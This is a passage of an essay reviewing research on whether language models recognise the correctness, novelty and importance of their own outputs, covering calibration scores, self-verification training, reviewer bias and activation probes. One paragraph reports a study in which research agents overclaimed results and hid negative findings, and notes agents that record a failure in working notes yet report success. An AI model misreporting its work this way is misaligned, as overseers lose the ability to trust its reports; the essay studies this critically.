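The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate such estimates are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

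*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used that baseline for 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mainly because it was very confident about wrong answers.

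The best models therefore did about as well as one person on short questions. But calibration alone is not enough for appreciation. A model that solves half the problems it attempts and states 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

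On the programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that models did badly on both measures.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate after reading the patch | AUROC before any patch | AUROC after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Unexpectedly, all three reviewers did slightly worse after reading the patch, although with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. The researchers suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

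*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve a question from its confidence afterwards that its particular answer is right. Only the later estimate can be evidence of appreciation, because a model can accurately estimate how often it solves such problems without having any information about the proof it has just written.

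Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for patches that worked and patches that failed, so it got no better at telling them apart. Claude lowered its estimates by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and its AUROC rose to 0.64. That suggests it was finding real faults, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

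Developers can train models to better estimate how likely their answers are to be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a method that improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks. A model may also have a better estimate than the one it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated estimates in the activations of models whose stated confidence was poorly calibrated.

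### The gap between generating and verifying

Checking a completed sudoku is usually easier than solving one. Researchers call the difference between producing an answer and checking it the generation-verification gap, and many methods for improving models assume that checking is easier. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues challenged this assumption by proposing that a model can generate something without being equally able to understand it. Their experiments with text and images supported the idea, though the results varied by task.

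Later work suggests that models can be either better or worse at checking answers than at generating them. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models check better than they generate only within a certain range of exposure to a fact in training. In mathematics, the difference depends a good deal on whether developers have trained the model to check.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Earlier models, which were rewarded in training for correct final answers, often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. When the team asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes.

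The team built that verifier by training a model on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier could give a proof the right score while inventing faults, so the team trained another model to check whether the faults were real. They then trained the proof writer to produce a proof followed by an honest assessment of it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a fatally flawed proof could still earn up to 24% of the full reward by saying so, but it earned nothing if it called the proof complete.

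After this training, the model could usefully rank its own work. It attempted each problem shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad 32 times and picked the proof it had scored highest. The chosen proofs were considerably better than average. DeepSeek's own verifier judged this comparison, and the model had learned to agree with that verifier, so some of the improvement may reflect shared mistakes. But mathematicians checked its best proofs from a larger search and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

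These are competition problems, which people already know have solutions of moderate length. A model trained on them might be worse at judging a proof that uses unfamiliar methods. Even so, the results undermine any general claim that models that write proofs cannot tell which ones are right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained only to check their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The two abilities therefore seem to overlap.

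### Judging its own text and a stranger's

In these experiments, a result is assessed either by the model in the session that produced it or by a fresh copy with no record of having written it. Models often judge their results less accurately in the original session. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that a model checking its own proof in the same session tended to accept its own arguments, including faulty ones. In a separate session, a fresh copy could not see the earlier reasoning, but it still missed subtle flaws because it reasoned in similar ways.

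*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models treat the same mistake in a user's text and in their own. The experimenter has to insert the mistake into the model's reply to keep it identical in both cases. On average, the models had a "blind spot" of 64.5%, a measure of how much less often they corrected an error in their own text than in a user's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% across the fourteen open models. The models could therefore recognise most of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

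Models do not always favour their own work, however. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than patches from another company's model, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about patches from either source.

The original session is better evidence of whether the model appreciated what it produced. Testing a fresh copy can show that the model can recognise such a result, but not that it recognised the result when it produced it. That ability is still worth establishing, because the inference in *Spero v. Ringold* about a chemist's own draft depends on it.

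### One correct proof among 64

A model that judges its own outputs with high accuracy can still accept mostly wrong ones when correct outputs are rare. Suppose a model writes 64 proofs of a conjecture and exactly one is correct. When it reviews them, it accepts a correct proof 90% of the time and a flawed proof 10% of the time. On average, it will accept 0.9 correct proofs and 6.3 flawed ones, so an accepted proof has only a 12.5% chance of being correct (0.9 out of 7.2), even though the model judges 90% of the proofs correctly.

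A model that rejected every proof would be more accurate, because it would be right about 63 of the 64 (98%), but it would never recognise a correct proof. How often the model accepts a flawed proof matters most, as the table shows for a model that accepts 90% of correct ones.

| Flawed proofs it accepts | Average number accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is right |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 45 | 2% |
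| 10% | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| 1% | 0.63 | 59% |
| 0.16% | 0.1 | 90% |

The 72% in the top row is the share of failing patches in the programming study that ordinary reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of working. For an accepted proof to be 90% likely to be correct, the model could accept only about one flawed proof in 630.

The same reviewer's acceptances would be much more reliable on an easier problem. If 32 of the 64 proofs were right, it would accept about 29 correct proofs and three flawed ones, so an accepted proof would be right 90% of the time. OpenAI's model had a similar success rate on the unit distance problem, which it solved about half the time when given the most computation. On a problem where one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a model that judged equally well would be nearly useless at finding the successful attempt.

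If the mistakes are independent, requiring two acceptances from the reviewer with the 10% error rate would raise the chance from 12.5% to 56%. But a model that misses a flaw once will probably miss it again, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

DeepSeek's search started with 64 proofs of each problem and ran 64 checks on each proof. It repeatedly revised the best proofs and stopped early if one passed all 64 checks. Passing them all depends on the reviewer's consistency as well as the proof's correctness. A correct proof with an independent 90% chance of passing each check would pass all 64 only about once in 850 tries. Shao and colleagues report that proofs of the fully solved problems did pass every check, so the model must have accepted those proofs almost every time it read them.

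### Judging what is new

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge novelty, using papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They collected highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and poorly rated papers whose originality most had disputed and none had praised. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate ideas in a single attempt, and assumed that these were less novel than the best human ideas. An expert compared human and Claude ideas in 30 pairs, mostly pairs that the strongest model had misjudged, and preferred the human idea every time.

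Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged the ideas. On human ideas shown one at a time, their scores ranged from 61 to 81 out of 100, even though the ideas came from opposite extremes. Their verdicts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In one version, the researchers told the model that reviewers had found one idea in a pair novel and the other not, and asked which was which. When they asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 56% of pairs containing a generated idea, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

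Looking up earlier work made little difference, even though novelty depends on what others have done. One model correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. So when Claude searched through 54 papers to see whether its number theory result was new, the search was only as reliable as its comparison of those papers with the result.

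Models also seem to favor the way models write. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reconstructed the research questions behind recent computer science papers and asked models to propose questions from the same background literature. In 50 cases, judges compared the human question with the best of five GPT-5.5 questions on how far each went beyond the obvious.

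| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the human question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts did not know which questions came from a model. They found many of the generated questions narrow and closely tied to the background papers. They agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so they are an imperfect standard, but both tended to have the opposite preference to the models. In the larger test, Gemini and DeepSeek both rated GPT-5.5's questions above their own, so favouritism towards their own output does not fully explain the models' preference. More likely, the models reward questions that sound as though they fill a gap in the literature.

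When models score ideas one at a time, they tend to avoid the highest and lowest scores. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found this when six leading models scored a set of 1,381 ideas that experts had rated from 1 to 5. A model that rarely gives the highest score will have difficulty singling out a historic result. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which introduced the set, found that models often gave reasons like the experts' but reached inaccurate verdicts.

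These failures would count against a model that announced a breakthrough, but they matter less under the patent test, which probably does not require a maker to know that he is first.

### Judging what is important

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied importance by looking at which theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Its contributors mark some theorems as main results, link some from lists of famous theorems, and refer to some by name. He showed an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, the theorems' statements without their names and asked how significant mathematicians would consider them.

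The model ranked a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one in 76% of pairs for main results, 81% for listed theorems and 77% for named ones. A simple statistical formula did slightly better, at 78%, 83% and 83%. It used measurements such as the length of the proof relative to the statement and the range of fields the proof drew on. The formula had an advantage because it used the proofs, and the model improved when it could read them too. Combining the two gave the best results, so each added some information that the other lacked.

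These scores are well above chance, but Mathlib consists mostly of established mathematics. Gangloff concluded that the model's particular strength was identifying which results mathematicians teach and survey. That ability would help more with a famous problem such as Erdős's than with a result that starts a new subject.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research methods had performed better in experiments. On 1,585 pairs, leading models without special training got about half right. This may slightly understate their ability, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding papers got 77% right.

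The trained system was right on 29 of 45 harder pairs, compared with 22 for the majority view of five experts. It also reached 63.6% accuracy on 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training. So a model can learn to predict results that specialists find hard to predict. But the method that does better on a benchmark may still be unimportant. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) comes closer to judging importance by training a model to predict which of two papers will receive more citations. The model based one correct prediction partly on how general the topic was and on citation patterns, which a model could assess without checking whether the paper was right.

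### What a model does with its result

A model can reach a correct answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models at each step of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended questions, a model gave the right answer at some earlier point but finished with a wrong one.

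Most of the models were small and reasoned about images, and an answer given when a model was interrupted may have been a guess it would not otherwise have written down. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) avoids the second problem by examining solutions that models wrote in their reasoning. On simpler puzzles, models often wrote the correct solution early and then kept exploring incorrect ones. The further exploration could be a sensible double check if the model returned to the correct solution, but if it ended with a wrong one, that is evidence that it did not recognize the correct one.

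A model can act on its results in more ways during a research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed Claude's results and rejected both. Claude had dropped its most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests that could not settle them, so nobody knows whether it discarded a good idea.

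Claude also reviewed its own drafts as it worked. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human experts later identified. Yet Claude responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, without rethinking the research. It seems to have recognised the faults without giving the serious ones enough weight. Because both papers were poor, the study cannot show whether Claude's reviews would have recommended accepting a good one.

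At other times Claude's actions did depend on the evidence. In one project, it tested a rival method, found that the results overturned its paper's main claim, and changed the paper. In the other, a new experiment seemed to reverse its negative finding, so it checked the statistics and found an error. These actions are better evidence of appreciation than a confident summary, because Claude did extra work that could have contradicted its current conclusion.

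*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that agents behaved less honestly across 100 research tasks. They often correctly identified a flaw but did not fix it, and 78.1% of the analyses showed overclaiming combined with hidden negative results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in their logs, so this behaviour probably varies with the task and the system. If an agent identifies a failure in its working notes and then reports success, its final report is a poor guide to what it recognised.

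We need a baseline to interpret what a model does, just as we do for what it says. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) had models work through simulated neuroscience projects based on 30 published papers, and sometimes gave them false results. A model passed if it immediately chose to repeat the experiment. When Cui showed models the false results in isolation and asked whether they were valid, many models were right only about half the time. During a project, the share of false results they challenged could be even lower.

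Cui attributes this to models losing their critical judgement during long tasks. That may be right, but the two figures are hard to compare because they also depend on how often each model repeats experiments in general. A model that repeated every experiment would catch every false result without having recognised that anything was wrong. It would be more informative to compare how often the same model repeats an experiment after a false result and after a true one.

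### Praise as a trained habit

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, so a model may learn to praise its work regardless of quality. Its praise would then be very weak evidence that it appreciates the work. The simplest control, as with stated confidence, is to compare what the model says after successes and failures.

The scoring also has to penalise a model that gives the same answer every time. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), which tests whether models can identify their own writing, gives equal weight to a model's own texts and others' texts. A model that claims everything as its own therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses. Researchers can weight correct and incorrect proofs equally too, even if the incorrect ones are far more common.

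A model might pass that test by responding to style, since correct proofs may also be longer or better organised. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas and separating the cases in which the longer idea lost. Neither made much difference to their trained system's accuracy. For proofs, a stricter control would alter one step so that the argument fails and keep the rest the same. Rewording the question would show whether the verdict depends on the proof or on the prompt. GPT-5.4 failed this kind of test badly when judging novelty.

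A judgement can still count if a model was trained to make it. Chemists also learn from teachers which results to trust, and DeepSeek's model learned to assess proofs because its developers rewarded honest assessments. If it can tell valid proofs from flawed ones on new problems, the ability is real regardless of how the model acquired it. But training a model to sound modest would not be enough. A model that learned to state 35% confidence in every patch would have been almost perfectly calibrated on GPT-5.2 Codex's tasks, but its confidence scores would not have distinguished the patches that worked from those that failed.

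## What probes of a model's internal states show

Even if a model has learned to state 35% confidence in every patch, its activations may still differ between patches that work and patches that fail. Researchers use probes to look for such differences without relying on what the model writes. Finding one shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but more evidence is needed to show that the model recognised anything.

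### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple one to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly:

1. They gave the model thousands of trivia questions and recorded its activations at one layer when it had read each question but not yet written anything.
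2. They let the model answer and labelled each answer right or wrong.
3. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the weights.
4. They scored new questions with these weights and checked whether the ones the model got right had higher scores.

Call the average for right answers a, the average for wrong answers b, and the activations for a new question h. The weights are w = a − b, and the midpoint between the averages is m = (a + b)/2. The score is then:

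score = (h − m) · w / |w|

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products, and |w| is the length of w. A positive score means h is closer to the average for right answers.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two questions that the model got right give (5, 6) and (7, 4), which average (6, 5). Two that it got wrong give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The weights are the difference between these averages, (4, 3), which has length 5, and the midpoint between the averages is (4, 3.5). A new question with activations (5, 4) differs from the midpoint by (1, 0.5), so it scores (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/5 = 1.1, and the probe predicts a right answer. A question with activations (2, 4) scores −1.3, so the probe predicts a wrong answer.

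Real layers are much larger. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B computes 5,376 numbers per token at each layer. With so many numbers, a probe can easily pick up an accidental pattern in the questions used to build it, so it should be judged only by its performance on new questions. Many studies choose the probe's weights by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the probe's estimated probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

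### An early method without labels

Nobody can label the answers to an open problem, but a probe can be trained without labels using contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. The probe is trained on pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", so that the probabilities it gives the two statements add up to about 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would fit, but 0.9 and 0.8 would not. Training also penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The method still does not identify which group of statements is true, because reversing every output would fit equally well.

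In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected that such a probe might find some other salient feature that differs between a statement and its opposite. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue similarly in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a probe could satisfy the same requirement by tracking, for example, what most Westerners believe. They had also found in earlier experiments that the method was unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

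Contrast-consistent search is now mainly of historical interest, and the more recent studies described below use labelled answers. But the objection applies to them too, because people can label only settled questions, and the true answers to those are usually the ones experts accept. A probe trained on these labels could therefore learn to detect expert opinion instead of truth, which could be a serious problem when a model discovers something unexpected. Most experts believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so such a probe might have rated the correct disproof as false.

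### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold facts that they do not state. For each question, they defined a model's knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scored higher. They calculated this share using scores based on the model's output probabilities, and again using a probe's estimates from its activations. If the probe ranked the answers better, they called the difference hidden knowledge.

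One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's estimate that it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
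| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one in all eight pairs, while Gemma's probability of writing each answer does so in only three. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three small open models. On average, the probe's ranking score was 40% higher than the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

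The researchers had to supply the answer in those cases, so the model resembles someone who cannot recall a name but can pick it from a list. The finding is relevant to appreciation because appreciation also concerns a result that already exists. However, ranking is a weaker ability than recognition. The probe's estimate for "Volvo Buses" was below one half, so the probe would probably have rejected all six answers if it had needed to accept or reject each one. Similarly, a model that can rank 64 proofs may put the best one first without indicating whether that proof is correct.

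A model's activations can also contain the right answer when the model chooses another. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy.

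### Confidence before the answer and confident mistakes

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia and tested it on other subjects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on new trivia questions and 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in (guessing would give 0.5). On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, its AUROC was 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B and between 0.53 and 0.60 for the other five models.

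Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, and these questions tended to have the lowest scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe may therefore measure confidence. Whether or not it does, it reads the activations before the model has produced an answer, so the score is no better evidence of appreciation than a model's confidence before it attempts a proof.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. A model whose training data often mentions Barack Obama and Chicago together may confidently but wrongly state that he was born there. If probes detect recall, they should catch mistakes about people who rarely appear in the training data but miss mistakes like this one.

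To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name in each question to the place where the model writes its answer. If this changed the output a lot, they attributed the mistake to a learned association with the name. Probes on Llama-3-8B distinguished other mistakes from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. For mistakes based on associations, the AUROCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.69.

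These lower scores are still above chance, so the activations seem to contain a little information about truth beyond recall. The experiments also covered only short factual answers from two small models, but the result suggests a risk for mathematical discoveries. A flawed proof built from famous theorems might produce strong recall at nearly every step, and a probe trained on trivia could then classify the proof as correct.

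### A verdict formed before anyone asks for it

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for information that appears after the answer. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer again and asked whether it was correct. Gemma rated 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

The researchers probed the activations at the line break right after the answer. Because the model processes text in order, those activations can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request to check it. The probe predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of outward signals, such as stated confidence.

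It would be easy to misread the first figure as meaning that Gemma almost always knew whether it was right. In fact it measures how well the probe predicted whether Gemma would approve an answer, and Gemma approved most of its wrong answers. The result is better evidence about timing. The information behind Gemma's verdict was largely present before anyone asked for one, which is what a court would want to know about the date of a belief. (The activations came from Gemma's second reading of its answer, so they don't show what happened while it was first writing.)

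Gemma could then answer again, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers also tried to predict which of its changed answers would be right. On 856 questions that Gemma first got wrong and then answered differently, the probe's AUROC was 0.614, while outward signals did no better than guessing.

As a control, Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier only on word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer. It scored just 0.564 at predicting Gemma's verdict, so wording cannot explain the probe's 0.986. But it scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was right, close to the probe's 0.614. So for these questions, there is only weak evidence that Gemma's activations indicate which mistakes it can fix. The evidence is stronger for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe scored 0.774 and outward signals scored 0.568. They also altered the activations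 to test whether the model uses them, and a later section covers experiments of this kind.

### Whether the support for an answer is stable

A model may give a correct answer that it would change if someone reworded the question. Shi, Li and colleagues examined this in 16 models in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (2026). They posed 4,411 factual and mathematical items in their original form and with different wording, formatting, context or language, for a total of 76,766 questions.

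The researchers recorded the model's activations just before each answer. Switching to another language shifts the activations for every item, so they first removed the shift common to all items. They then measured how far each item's activations had still moved, compared with the usual distance between two different items of the same type. An item is stable if this remaining movement is small.

Models were more likely to stay right on stable items when the question changed. Of the items Qwen2.5-7B first got right, it answered new versions correctly 83.8% of the time for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones. On one unstable item, a model correctly named Nickelodeon as the network of the TV series *Zoey 101*, but answered MTV when the researchers changed the form of the question.

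This kind of evidence is useful because conception requires a definite and permanent idea. In the CRISPR dispute, the board ruled against Doudna and Charpentier's side partly because their scientists were still considering other designs. If a model's activations for a construction change whenever somebody rephrases the problem, its idea of that construction may not be settled.

But a stable idea can be wrong. Gemma-3-1B averaged only 2% accuracy across the different versions of the mathematical questions, yet its average stability score on them was 0.68. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an accuracy of 76% and a stability score of 0.57. As Shi and colleagues note, stability better predicts which of a model's answers will last than which model is more accurate.

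### Could an outside reader predict it just as well?

Suppose a probe uses a model's activations to predict whether the model will answer each of 1,000 questions correctly, and its predictions are right for 800 of them. Someone who sees only the questions and the model's past results predicts correctly for 790. The difference of ten could easily be chance. Most of the probe's accuracy could therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones, since anyone can guess that a model will know the capital of France but may not know who made an obscure bus.

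Researchers call information privileged knowledge if it is in a model's internal states but unavailable to an outside observer of the same text. A probe is evidence of such knowledge only if it outperforms a good outside reader, and some probes do not. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) used embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, as outside readers. The best embedding model predicted which facts Llama-3.1-8B would judge correctly, scoring an AUROC of 0.81 on one small sample of facts, while a probe of Llama's own activations scored 0.61.

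Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had mixed results. On trivia questions, a classifier that saw only an embedding of the question beat the probe for five of their six models. But when they tested both, without further training, on questions about cities, birth years and simple arithmetic, the probe did better for every model. The classifier had probably learned some patterns specific to trivia questions.

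In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of a model's own activations with those of other models. They asked three models of similar size, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the same factual and mathematical questions. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations for the question and others on Gemma's and Qwen's. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

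The researchers suspected this was because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Gemma's activations can therefore help predict Llama's success simply by containing information about Gemma's own success.

The earlier example shows how this could hide a real difference. Suppose two models agree on 800 of the 1,000 questions, and each probe predicts 680 of those correctly. On the other 200, the model's own probe predicts 120 correctly and the outside probe predicts 110.

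| Questions | Model's own probe | Outside probe |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree (800) | 680 (85%) | 680 (85%) |
| Models disagree (200) | 120 (60%) | 110 (55%) |
| All (1,000) | 800 (80%) | 790 (79%) |

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but compared them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. If they had trained only on those questions, an outside probe could have learned to predict whether its own model was right and reverse that prediction.

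On disputed factual questions, probes of a model's own activations outperformed the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and question set. They typically closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's memory. There was no advantage on mathematical questions. Adding a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, did not change the overall pattern.

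This is good evidence that models have a small amount of privileged knowledge of whether they will recall a fact. When the comparison included the larger model, the published differences imply that the probe of Gemma's own activations had an average AUROC of about 0.53 on disputed trivia questions, against 0.50 for the best outside probe, where 0.50 is chance.

The test also seems to put the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's activations contain information about Llama's success, that information supports the wrong prediction about Gemma on every question where the two models had opposite results. This may explain some of the gap. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the gap does not arise because disputed questions are harder, since difficulty should have affected both probes equally.

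In a further test, each question was reduced to its names and nouns. On the factual sets, a probe of the model's activations for this stripped text kept 54% to 75% of the original probe's advantage over guessing. Much of what probes detect therefore seems to be how familiar the model is with a subject.

A model could recognise a correct proof without any privileged knowledge. Patent courts look for evidence that would also have convinced other specialists, so a fact that another model could recognise may suit their purpose. The outside comparison tests whether a probe's success depends on the model being probed. Ashuach and colleagues also read the activations before the model answered, so their result for mathematics does not show what a model can recognise in a finished proof.

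### Reading old photographs

The inventors in *Langer v. Kaufman* lost because nobody had interpreted their X-ray photographs at the time. A researcher who probes a model may be like the expert who read those photographs years later, except that the researcher reads activations and gets the expertise to do so from labelled answers. In that case, the recognition could belong entirely to the researcher.

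*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) overlooks this difficulty. It compares probes with methods for decoding brain scans and describes a probe that separated true statements from false ones using a model's activations. It concludes that the model itself determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers. The experiment shows only that someone with labelled examples can use the activations in those layers to tell the statements apart. The same discussion notes that the information later disappears or becomes harder to separate, so the model may never have used it.

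A hypothetical probe as capable as a leading mathematician could be applied to a model's first layer, where the activations contain little more than the words of a proof. The probe could work through the argument itself and correctly classify it as valid. This would show that the probe can recognise a valid proof, but not whether the model can.

Researchers reduce this risk by keeping probes simple. A probe that only computes a weighted sum cannot check a long proof, so if it predicts validity well on new proofs, the network must have done most of the checking. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probe performed well with only 160 labelled questions, which suggests that the researcher's labels added little. The expert in *Langer* contributed more, because he had to know what the new form's pattern looked like.

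The comparison with photographs is also imperfect because Langer's photographs sat in a file, whereas a model uses the activations of one layer to compute the next. A pattern that a probe detects is therefore available to later layers, but they may use other information in the same activations instead. To find out, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the model's output changes.

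Of the courts' four requirements, the date is the one a probe can best establish, because developers can identify exactly which words the model had processed when it computed a set of activations and exclude anything it read later. A probe can also provide some evidence of a belief, but it cannot show by itself that the model considered the evidence for its result and understood what that evidence showed.

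### When a pattern counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal pattern as a belief. They regard each as a matter of degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | What probes can show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern is usually right about things the model should know | Probes can meet this on settled questions |
| Coherence | Opposite statements get opposite readings, and rewordings get the same one | Probes can test this, and some early ones failed |
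| Uniformity | One way of reading the pattern works across subjects | Some probes work across factual subjects but fail on mathematics |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern to decide what to write | A probe alone cannot show this |

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to measure, but a probe can meet it for the wrong reason. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Their data contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe that gives a sentence and its negation similar scores is more likely to be detecting familiar combinations of words than beliefs.

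Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Researchers could apply the same kind of test to a new proof before mathematicians have checked it. The probe's reading for "this proof is valid" should be the opposite of its reading for "this proof contains an error", and renaming the variables should not change either. A model could pass this test and still be wrong, but failing it would be a good reason to ignore the probe.

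The evidence is mixed on whether what probes detect is uniform across subjects. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate probes on different subjects, most of the probes' weights had almost nothing in common, though those for cities and notable people were among the exceptions. A probe trained on trivia worked across several factual subjects but was nearly useless on math word problems. A probe's success on trivia is therefore a poor reason to trust it on proofs.

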